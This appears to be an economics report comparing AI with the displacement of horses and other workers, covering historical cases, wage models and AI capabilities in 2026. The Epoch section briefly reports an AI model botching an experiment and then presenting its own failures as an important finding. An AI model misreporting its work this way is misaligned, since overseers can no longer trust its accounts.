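Another group of models separates AI that needs some human work for each unit of output from AI that needs none. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) describes firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to experts. Autonomous AI can take either role, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, but the gains go mainly to the most knowledgeable people. Non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, because it helps them without competing for their work.

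Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers what happens when there is more computing capacity than problems to use it on. If every problem still requires a human act, human time is the scarce input and all income goes to labour, but if no human act is required, everyone who knows less than the AI is out of work. As in the employment formula, needing very little labour has a very different outcome from needing none.

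Garicano argues that people could be displaced as horses were only if AI is autonomous, there is more computing capacity than the available problems need, and it costs too much to turn new needs into problems that AI can attempt. If AI is not autonomous, people earn a wage because every problem needs a person. If either of the other two conditions fails, computing capacity is scarce, and people earn a wage because their work saves some of it. But the model leaves out upkeep, so a positive wage may not cover a person's living costs. A horse's work in 1940 still had value because it saved its owner some tractor time, but that value was not always enough to pay for feed and care.

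### The cases compared

The table scores eight cases on conditions drawn from these models and the histories. "Total" means total displacement in the use named in the first column.

| Case | Outcome | Task coverage | Residual tasks | Demand for the output | Earnings against upkeep | Other uses for the displaced | Rules or tastes favouring the old way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weaving, British cotton | Total | Coarse cloth first, then nearly all | To factory weavers | Grew | Fell to subsistence | Few before the 1820s | Weavers disliked factories |
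| Machine weaving, 19th century | Partial, jobs grew | About 96% of the labour | Stayed with weavers | Grew strongly | Above | Not needed | Little effect |
| Horses under railways | Partial, numbers grew | Long trips only | Stayed with horses | Grew strongly for short trips | Above | Farms, city haulage | Little effect |
| Horses under engines | Total | Nearly all by the early 1940s | To later machines | Grew | Fell below | Recreation | Habit and affection |
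| Operators switching local calls | Total | All but dialling | To callers | Grew | Machine cheaper, first in cities | Offices, restaurants | Some callers disliked dialling |
| Human computers | Total | All arithmetic, later plotting | To programmers and engineers | Grew enormously | Far below | Programming, for some | Little effect |
| Elevator operators | Nearly total | All but choosing the floor | To passengers and doormen | Probably grew | Far below in new buildings | Little recorded | Fear, possibly union contracts |
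| Bank tellers | Partial so far | Cash handling, later most transactions | Stayed with tellers, but shrank | Branches grew, then fell | Above for the remaining work | Other jobs | Some customers preferred tellers |

Some of these scores are rough judgements, especially those for how people earned a living afterwards. The total and partial cases differ most clearly in the residual tasks column. In every total case, the tasks that machines could not do passed to someone else or to later machines, while in every partial case the old worker or animal kept some of them. This is partly true by definition, since a worker with no tasks left has no job, but it is still useful because one can ask where the residual tasks might go before anyone loses a job. The share of work that the machine covers is a poorer guide, as the row for machine weaving shows.

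Losing the residual tasks was necessary for total displacement, but not sufficient everywhere. The work also had to pay less than the old worker would accept. Hand looms survived for decades in Britain while weavers' pay collapsed, and for much longer in India, where labour was cheaper. This second condition mattered most when the machine had only a small advantage, as early power looms and tractors did. When the advantage was large, pay fell below what workers would accept almost automatically. To match the price of calculation on a 1960s computer, a human computer would have had to work for about 1/90,000 of an ordinary wage.

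In these cases the two conditions together look sufficient for total displacement from ordinary production, given enough time. Neither was sufficient alone.

### Why demand did not save the old jobs

Human computers are the strongest evidence against the claim that elastic demand protects jobs. If making calculation cheaper were enough to increase employment, theirs should have been among the fastest-growing occupations, but machines did the extra calculation.

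Demand also grew in the other total cases in the table, with the possible exception of elevator rides, for which nobody seems to have kept a good count. But in the partial cases, demand raised the number of weavers and urban horses, and teller jobs held up while banks were opening branches. Elastic demand therefore helps predict how many jobs remain if the old worker keeps a residual task, but it is little help in predicting whether the worker will keep one.

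Cheap calculation created work for people in general, including jobs for programmers, but this demand did little to protect the occupation of human computer. As far as the surviving records show, most human computers did not become programmers.

Demand can also respond weakly because the machine saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that automation can reduce the total demand for labour when the replaced workers earned low wages and the machine costs only slightly less. The workers lose the task, but the price barely falls, so buyers have little reason to buy more.

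### What affected harm and speed

Whether displaced workers and animals had other work to go to determined if the loss spread from one use to a whole kind of labour, but not if the original occupation survived. Horses had other work after the railways came, but not after internal combustion engines did. People have so far had other work to go to, partly because new kinds of work appeared. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of American employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

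Moving to other work often costs people money, though. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by traits such as education, age and sex, from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person fell 8.2%.

Better-paid work elsewhere can speed up the end of an occupation, because workers leave sooner and employers then have more reason to buy machines.

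Most of the remaining influences changed only the timing. Small telephone exchanges automated once switches became cheaper, elevator owners waited for old machinery to wear out, and southern landowners kept mules and tenant families until a machine could pick cotton. Passengers' fear delayed automatic elevators a little. The last few tasks can take especially long to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that improve with the data they collect, and finds that labour's share of tasks shrinks ever more slowly, even in an economy that eventually automates everything.

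### A test: firemen on diesel locomotives

Work rules had little effect in most of the eight cases, so those cases are poor evidence on whether rules can stop displacement or only delay it. The case of American railway firemen, which was not used to work out the conditions, is a better test.

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire. A diesel engine has no fire to feed, so the fireman's main task disappeared, which in Bessen's terms is closer to obsolescence than to automation. Some tasks remained, such as watching the track from the left side of the cab. By the conditions above, the job should have survived only if those tasks had to stay with the fireman.

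Arbitrators found in 1963 that firemen on diesels did useful work, but that a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train and could make the fireman unnecessary. The union argued that firemen also reduced accidents, spared engineers from overwork and formed a pool of trained men who could become engineers. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel that President Nixon appointed to prevent a rail strike, found the evidence on safety and workload unconvincing. It recommended a separate training programme to supply new engineers.

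The conditions therefore predict total displacement, but rules delayed it for decades. The firemen's union began signing agreements to keep firemen on diesels in 1933, and nearly every American railway accepted such terms in 1937, according to the history in the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967). The railways tried to end the practice in 1959. Congress imposed arbitration in 1963 to prevent a national strike, and the panel ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were "not necessary", Time reported.

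The award let railways eliminate 90% of these posts but guaranteed lifetime work to firemen with more than ten years' service and a comparable job to those with at least two. The railways removed 18,000 firemen, about 55% of the number Time gave, and paid about $36 million in separation benefits.

In 1970 about 20,000 firemen still worked, including those on passenger trains. The union wanted a large part of the lost jobs back, and the railways estimated that restoring all 18,000 would cost $233 million a year. Emergency Board No. 177 instead proposed that railways hire no new firemen and let the job disappear as people left. It also asked the union to stop opposing the repeal of state laws that required full crews.

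In 1985, 26 years after the railways had completed the change to diesel, another presidential panel recommended eliminating about 5,000 firemen's jobs by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

The prediction was right about the direction, and the rules affected only the speed. But the delay was so long that a fireman who started work in 1937 could have spent his whole career in a job that the technology had made unnecessary, which for him was as good as permanent protection. The railways and their customers paid for the delay, which is why the dispute kept coming back.

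### Cases that people remember

Most of the cases in the table are famous because of how they ended, so the table doesn't show how often total displacement happens. Five of its eight cases are total or nearly total, while Bessen found that automation had eliminated one of 271 occupations. But Bessen's count understates total displacement, because it misses specialised jobs such as setting up bowling pins.

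The selection of cases also makes the conditions look more reliable than they may be. Showing that they are sufficient would require a list of every machine that met them, including any that displaced nobody, and such failures seldom become well known. The firemen do not solve this problem, because people remember them for having a job that had outlived its purpose.

Hindsight makes the scoring easier too. In 1995 an observer could reasonably have expected tellers to keep the tasks that cash machines could not do. Few people would have guessed that customers would soon do much of their banking by phone. "Partial" describes a case at a particular date, and in several of the partial cases displacement later went much further. Horses working alongside railways looked safe in 1900, and the number of telephone operators was near its peak in the 1970s.

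Comparisons within a single case are less vulnerable to selection bias. Wheat farmers bought tractors before corn farmers did, which supports the idea that task coverage matters. Ulster adopted power looms after wages rose, which supports the idea that earnings matter. The evidence is thinner for the destination of residual tasks, the condition that most clearly separates the table's total cases from its partial ones. It comes mostly from one observation per case, and in the bank that Autor and colleagues studied, two sets of managers with the same technology made different choices.

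## Could people follow the horse? The argument from 1966 to 2026

For about 60 years, economists have argued over whether machines could displace human labour as a whole, the way engines displaced the working horse. The argument is mainly about wages. A farm horse could pull as hard in 1950 as in 1900, but its work no longer paid for its upkeep. Most replies to the comparison give good reasons to expect that people will always have something useful to do, but weaker reasons to expect that it will pay enough to live on.

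### Leontief's warning

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for a method of tracing how industries supply one another, compared workers with horses as early as 1966. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used horses to show that output per worker is a poor guide to demand for workers. If the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, output per horse rises every year, even though tractors are steadily making horses a worse buy.

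Leontief thought the United States had avoided this problem before 1945 by working less. The average week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which absorbed much of the labour that machines saved. The week then stopped getting shorter, so he expected further labour savings to cause unemployment.

He made the comparison most fully in a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Lower wages could delay this, just as smaller rations of oats could have kept horses in work a little longer. But it would only be a delay, because rations could shrink only so far and tractors could keep improving without limit. He also expected people to spend more on services as they got richer, which would hide the loss of jobs for a while. That shift would have to slow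 once services made up 60, 70 or 90% of output.

When Leontief published a similar essay in September 1982, American unemployment had just passed 10%, and he described it as rising chronically from one business cycle to the next. The rise ended there, and Conversable Economist (2016) lists several later periods when unemployment was 5.5% or lower. It adds that Leontief wrote very little about new industries. Wage inequality grew, but mass joblessness never came, and most economists stopped taking the horse comparison seriously.

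The failed forecast is good evidence that the computers of the 1980s were not like the tractor. It is much weaker evidence about a machine that could do nearly all human work, because nobody had one. The MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee made this point in 2015 in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*. The "lump of labour fallacy" is economists' name for assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to do. The number of American horses was still growing in 1900, so an observer then could have accused anyone worried about them of a "lump of equine labor fallacy". Demand for transport then grew enormously, but horses got almost none of the work.

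Brynjolfsson and McAfee still thought that Leontief had missed important differences between people and horses. People want some services from other people, they can own capital, and they can vote or revolt. Porter (2016) reported in a New York Times column, *Jobs threatened by machines*, that concern about automation, once considered "stupid", was gaining respect.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

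In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth gave the standard reply that comparative advantage should leave most workers with useful tasks. But they accepted that some workers' wages might need topping up through redistribution.

The economist Brad DeLong answered them in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*. He wrote that a century earlier one could just as easily have said that most horses would still have useful tasks. He thought people had benefited from earlier machines because each, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human brain to control it, an advantage people lose when a machine controls itself.

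The standard reply has the same gap for people as for the horse in the farm example, which kept its comparative advantage in cultivating after the work had stopped paying for its upkeep. If a person completes a units of a task in an hour, and a machine that costs r an hour completes b, an employer will pay the person at most:

r × a/b

A person has a comparative advantage in the task where a/b is highest, but this has no effect on r. Suppose an AI system costs $50 an hour and can draft 20 letters or plan five deliveries in that time, while a person can draft one letter or plan one delivery. The person has a comparative advantage in planning deliveries and can earn up to $10 an hour doing it. If the AI system's cost falls to $5 an hour, the most the person can earn falls to $1 an hour.

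Whether $1 is enough depends on prices. If the same technology makes everything ten times cheaper, $1 buys what $10 did before. But if half of the person's spending goes on land and other things whose prices don't change, the old standard of living costs $5.50 for each hour worked, and the job pays $1. Farm horses lost out in a similar way, because their feed got cheaper but their stabling and care did not.

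Acemoglu and Restrepo replied to Leontief more directly in *The Race Between Man and Machine*. They argued that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. Railways replaced stagecoaches, for example, but also created work for engineers, machinists and conductors. If new tasks keep appearing and people's advantage in them is large, employment and the labour share (the part of total income that goes to workers) can remain stable despite rapid automation. This explains the difference between people and horses better than comparative advantage alone, but it depends on people learning new tasks sooner or more cheaply than machines do. That was true for every machine in the historical cases but may not be true for general-purpose AI.

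### When capital can work alone

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives two further reasons why people should do better than horses. First, engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that one engine replaced about the same number of horses in every task. AI, by contrast, is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. Second, people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital, as a farmer does when driving a tractor.

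Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses in the sense Tabarrok means, because they were much better at ploughing than at cultivating corn. This only delayed the horses' replacement. Horses also benefited from capital, such as canals.

Tabarrok notes that if AI is an imperfect substitute for people, they physically produce more when there is more AI to work alongside. But they can still earn less, because the price of what they make can fall faster than their output rises.

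A simple model tests the claim about capital. Suppose capital can either work with people or work alone, as a robot or an AI system would:

Y = A_h K_h^(1−α) L^α + A_r K_r

Y is total output, L is the number of workers, K_h is the capital that people work with, and K_r is the capital that works without them. A_h and A_r measure how productive each arrangement is. The exponent α is labour's share of the income from the arrangement in which people work with capital.

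Wages follow in four steps:

1. Owners move capital to wherever it earns more, until both uses pay the same return: (1−α) A_h (L/K_h)^α = A_r.
2. This fixes the capital per worker: K_h/L = [(1−α) A_h/A_r]^(1/α). As machines get better at working alone, owners leave less capital with people.
3. A worker earns what one more worker would add: w = α A_h (K_h/L)^(1−α). Putting in the result of step 2 makes the wage proportional to A_h^(1/α) × A_r^(−(1−α)/α).
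4. If A_h grows at rate g_h and A_r at rate g_r, the wage therefore grows at [g_h − (1−α) g_r]/α.

Wages hold steady or rise only if A_h grows at least (1−α) times as fast as A_r. A common value for α is two thirds, so the productivity of people with their tools must grow at least a third as fast as that of machines working alone. If A_r grows 10% a year and A_h grows 2%, wages fall by about 2% a year and halve in roughly 35 years, while the capital each worker uses shrinks by about 12% a year. If A_h grew 5% a year instead, wages would rise by 2.5% a year.

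Being able to use capital does not protect people if its owners can earn more by putting it elsewhere. Once some capital is used without workers, the capital each worker uses depends only on A_h and A_r, so all additional capital goes to the machines. Saving more therefore has no effect on wages in this model, whereas Tabarrok expects the accumulation of capital to raise them.

This result depends partly on the assumption that people and machines make the same product. If they make different things, people's products can become scarcer relative to everything else and rise in price, which supports wages. The return on capital also equals A_r, so if A_r grew 10% a year, the return would rise from, say, 5% to 50% in about 24 years. Nothing like that has happened in a modern economy. The model is useful for showing what wages depend on, but the 2% fall is not a forecast.

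### Wages if AI can do every job

Other models begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the tasks people can. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes an economy in which tasks differ in complexity and machines can perform increasingly complex ones over time. If complexity has no upper limit and enough of the work is very complex, people always have something to do and wages may rise forever. If complexity has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, when automation outpaces capital accumulation and leaves too many workers for the remaining jobs.

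*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the last stage as a race too. The set of tasks that need people shrinks, while technology makes people more productive in the remaining tasks. Labour income depends on which change is faster.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a milder result from an equally strong assumption. AI can do all work, given enough computing capacity, and that capacity keeps growing. Restrepo separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work it can do without, such as crafts or hospitality. AI eventually does all of the first kind, though people may do some of it as well. Some of the second kind may stay entirely with people. In the simplest case, total output becomes:

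Y = A (Q + C)

A worker's wage equals the output that could be produced with the computing capacity needed to replicate their work. The wage is positive because capacity is scarce and the worker saves some of it. But it stops growing while the economy continues to expand, so labour's share falls toward zero. That share is C/(Q + C), where Q is the economy's computing capacity and C is the capacity needed to replicate the work of everyone alive.

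Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take a while. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. Eight billion brains at the lower figure come to 8 × 10^25, or 80,000 times as much as the computers. By this measure, labour's share would not fall to half until computing capacity had grown at least 80,000-fold. The measure may greatly overstate labour's share, though, since a pocket calculator replaced human arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a brain's capacity.

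In the model's most reassuring result, workers as a group never earn less than they did before AGI. Restrepo proves this by imagining that some of them move to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. A competitive market therefore has to pay them at least that much to stay.

The proof works only if human skill and computing capacity are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land, energy and buildings, which the AI economy would be bidding for too. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to expand the supply of many such resources. He also shows that the combined income from wages and these resources would still rise. That explains why the capital model above gives a gloomier result for wages alone. Unlike a hired hand, a farmer who owns a field can always go back to working it, so the farmer's total income has a floor.

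The guarantee also covers only the total, so particular groups of workers can still lose badly. How suddenly they lose depends on what is limiting automation. If computing capacity is short, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages adjust gradually too. If capacity is plentiful and software is the limit, a skilled group's pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of the group's tasks.

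*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes another way for wages to drop abruptly. In one of its examples, small firms run by people survive alongside AI firms until AI gets good enough at coordination for very large AI firms to undercut them. Until then, the small firms hold wages up by more than their share of output would suggest. When they disappear, wages fall to whatever workers can get elsewhere.

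### Would people still pay for people?

This matters little if customers insist on human service. Albrecht (2026) defines a collapse of human labour in *You are not a horse* as zero demand for it. That would require that no spending reach anyone in the supply chain, including the people who ship a product or clean the building where it was made. When AI makes something cheaper, buyers spend the saving on something else, and Albrecht thinks some of that spending will always go to things that involve people.

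Albrecht gives a lower bound. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and that 30% of what people spend on the remaining 15% pays for human labour. Labour's share of income is then:

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

If labour's share starts at 60%, output has to grow 0.60/0.045, or about 13-fold, for total pay to stay the same. Over 50 years this takes growth of about 5% a year. Over 20 years it takes nearly 14%. The result is also very sensitive to the two assumed numbers:

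| Spending that still involves people | Labour's part of that spending | Labour's share of income | Growth in output needed to keep total pay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 4-fold |
| 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 13-fold |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 40-fold |

So 4.5% is a floor only if one accepts the 15% and the 30%. Zero is also a strange threshold, because demand for horses never fell to zero either. People still pay for races and pony rides, but engines reduced demand to a level that could support far fewer horses. Workers' prospects likewise depend on the remaining spending per person, with everyone who has lost other work competing for it.

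Albrecht's evidence that spending will keep reaching workers is mostly historical. As goods got cheaper over the 20th century, Americans shifted their spending to services, which pay more of their income to workers. The industries that buy the most software have a labour share of 67%, against 55% for those that buy the least. But an industry can buy software without automating its work, and spending moved to services when machines could perform few of those services.

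Imas has more direct evidence in *What will be scarce?*. He expects people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what they are buying. In experiments with Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would be unable to buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off. Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to a print's value when a person had made the art, but only 21% when AI had. Bidders seem to have felt that anything made by AI could be made again.

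The experiment measures how much value exclusivity adds to each kind of art, not how much extra people will pay for human work in general. It also covers only art, where buyers have always cared who made the work. Imas argues that people care in the same way about who provides teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He notes that sectors like these employ nearly 50 million Americans and that richer households spend disproportionately on them. Those jobs must include a great deal of work that customers would happily hand to a machine. People hire a nurse partly for company and partly for treatment, and we can't tell from current spending how much they pay for each. Bank customers also seemed to value their tellers, but most stopped visiting them once they could bank by phone.

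The economist Philip Trammell makes the opposite case in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He notes that in every standard model, labour's share falls toward zero if automation goes far enough, and asks whether a taste for human services could prevent it. As Albrecht summarises the essay, the answer is probably not, for four reasons:

- AI will keep inventing new products that compete for the same money.
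- Human services take up time, and an hour at a concert is an hour away from some better AI entertainment.
- Land, status goods and research are scarce too, and will absorb part of what people spend on scarce things.
- Machines will keep getting cheaper to build, so investment can take an ever larger part of income.

Trammell compares human services to the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soft drink market. Many people still like it, but its share fell below 20% as companies brought out diet versions, energy drinks and flavoured water.

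In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet almost no spending goes to performers, presumably because there are so many other things to buy. How billionaires spend today may therefore be a poor guide to how ordinary people will spend when they are that rich. Imas replies that performers are far too narrow a category and that the categories to look at are care and education.

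Imas and Trammell disagree less than it seems. Imas claims only that labour's share will stay substantial, not that it will hold at its present level. He also limits the argument to rich countries, and worries about poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods. Trammell's argument is about the very long run. The evidence favours Imas for the next few decades, because people plainly value some human contact and tastes change slowly. Trammell's argument is stronger over a longer period, since nobody has shown that the taste for human work can keep up with an unlimited supply of new alternatives.

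Rules could also reserve work for people. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* quotes Korinek and Suh on jobs, such as priest and judge, that a society might choose to keep human. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything.

### Ownership, votes and numbers

People can own machines, which protects the income of those who own enough of them but doesn't protect wages. Leontief liked to describe a prosperous Iowa farm where the family works far fewer hours than its grandparents did. The family's labour, valued at the going wage, might be worth less than the grandparents' was, but the family lives much better because it also earns the return on its machinery. Conversable Economist objects that about 90% of the neighbouring families had left farming by then, so the example describes the families who ended up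 with the capital.

Tabarrok writes that humans own the AI and will spend the gains on one another. That is true of humanity as a whole, but a person without savings owns no more AI than a horse does. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite estimates that the poorer half of the population generally holds around 5% of total wealth, and that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. They suggest spreading ownership through a fund like Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 that year. A payment of that size would help, but it is far too little to live on.

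People can also vote, as Leontief stressed. He joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. He proposed sharing out the remaining work through shorter hours and making up the lost pay with public transfers. He warned against making it up with higher hourly wages, because that would give employers another reason to buy machines.

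Voters can therefore protect their incomes quite directly, and their wages to a lesser extent. Governments can support wages by employing more people in public services. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models labour's overall share of income as an average of its shares in the market sector and in public services, weighted by the size of each sector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labour receives 20% of income in a heavily automated market sector and 70% in public services. Expanding public services from 20% to 40% of the economy would raise labour's overall share from 30% to 40%. The effect fades if governments automate their services too.

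The vote protects people only if they have it and use it this way. Most hand-loom weavers had no vote, and nobody compensated them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt. The threat of revolt gives governments a reason to act before things get that bad, but it doesn't itself provide an income.

The last difference is that people do not have children to meet employers' demand for labour, whereas breeders cut back when horse prices fell. This does not protect workers' wages or income. In one respect it leaves workers worse off, because a shrinking supply of labour would have helped to hold up the pay of those who remained. Leontief noted that technological unemployment would not exist if the population suddenly began to shrink. Birth rates have fallen in many countries for other reasons, but a child born this year will be looking for work in the 2040s, whatever wages are by then.

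## What general-purpose AI could do, and at what cost, by late 2026

By December 2026, AI could solve famous open problems in mathematics and write nearly all the code at a leading AI company. But it could not complete most freelance projects to a professional standard, and it could do little physical work apart from driving. It therefore met the technical conditions for totally displacing workers from some tasks, but seldom from all the tasks of an occupation.

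| Kind of work | What AI could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Solve long-standing problems and write proofs that a computer can check | Most problems stayed unsolved, and people still chose and explained them |
| Programming at an AI company | Write over 90% of the code | People set the goals and reviewed the results |
| Freelance projects done on a computer | Complete about one in six to a professional standard | The rest needed a person |
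| Everyday work at a research group | Meet about two thirds of the requirements | Nearly every result needed revision |
| City driving | Drive without a person, with far fewer injury crashes | Freeways and road works |
| Other physical work | A few repeated tasks | Nearly everything else |

These limits were changing quickly. Tractors took about 25 years to go from ploughing to doing almost every job on a farm, while some measures of AI changed several-fold within 2026.

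### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic uses its AI model, Claude, to write most of its own code. The company's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share at more than 80% in May 2026. Citing a securities filing, Infobae reported in October that the share had passed 90% in September. Each engineer was then contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so expertise was still valuable.

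But Claude was starting to take over some of the planning too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

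All this code sped up research much less than one might expect. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If so, projects still took more than half their original time, even with AI writing most of the code. Some of that time goes to reviewing code, which The Next Web identifies as the new bottleneck. Review keeps engineers employed for now, but the bottleneck also gives the company a strong reason to automate review next.

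### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them with almost no human help.

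AI has solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

People still choose problems, check proofs, and simplify and explain the results. In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reports on his blog that they credited AI with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

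Checking looks like the least secure of these tasks. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a computer check catches. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, but this takes far less work than checking every line.

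Simplifying and explaining may not remain human tasks much longer, because AI already writes fluent technical prose. Choosing problems could last longer, since it depends on what people want to know. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. AI can't understand things for people, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will be paid to understand them. Universities may keep paying mathematicians to understand results they did not find, or they may employ fewer mathematicians. The history of human computers gives little reassurance, because they lost nearly all their work even as society came to want far more calculation.

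### Paid projects and office work

A computer can check a proof, but it usually can't tell whether a client will like a building design or an advertisement. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work of the second kind, using 240 paid projects from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An AI agent, a system that carries out a job in many steps using software and files, attempts each project. Human judges compare the result with a professional's work.

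When the index launched in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Eight months later, the figure was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, so the best agent still failed on about five projects in six.

Even a perfect score on the index would not prove that AI could replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index leaves out finding clients and working out what they want, which make up much of a freelancer's job.

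The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on the group's own work, from designing graphics to planning experiments. It gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

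This does not mean that AI could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An expert would still have had to catch the mistake.

Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch's researchers dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in their daily work. They repeated the test in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of these models met the standard for an employee.

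Some experienced users rate AI more favourably. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and therefore most whole jobs. Mollick also finds that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. That may explain how AI can impress an expert user and still fail Epoch's test, where one bad part can spoil a result.

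Another gap is learning on the job. An employee told once how the firm likes its charts can usually remember it. Epoch AI tested for this kind of learning by having models play a complicated board game repeatedly, and found little evidence that they improved with experience (*The Epoch Brief*, July 2026).

### Longer tasks and reliability

The non-profit METR measures an AI agent's "50% time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this is not how long an agent can work by itself. METR's human times probably overstate how long the tasks would take an expert doing them as part of their job, because the people it timed knew less about the tasks' background.

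METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, The Next Web reports. That is an eightfold increase each year. But the test can no longer measure the newest models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The test had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

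A firm can replace a worker with AI only if the AI is reliable or its mistakes are cheap to catch. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra was much faster than OpenAI's previous model but still lost more than a quarter of the marks. It scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the previous model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

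Small risks of failure also add up over time. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays and 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. If each day's outcome were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a work week about 16% of the time (0.696⁵). People have bad days at work too, but they often notice the problem and ask for help.

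### What a finished task costs

AI's price is falling faster than its reliability is improving. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

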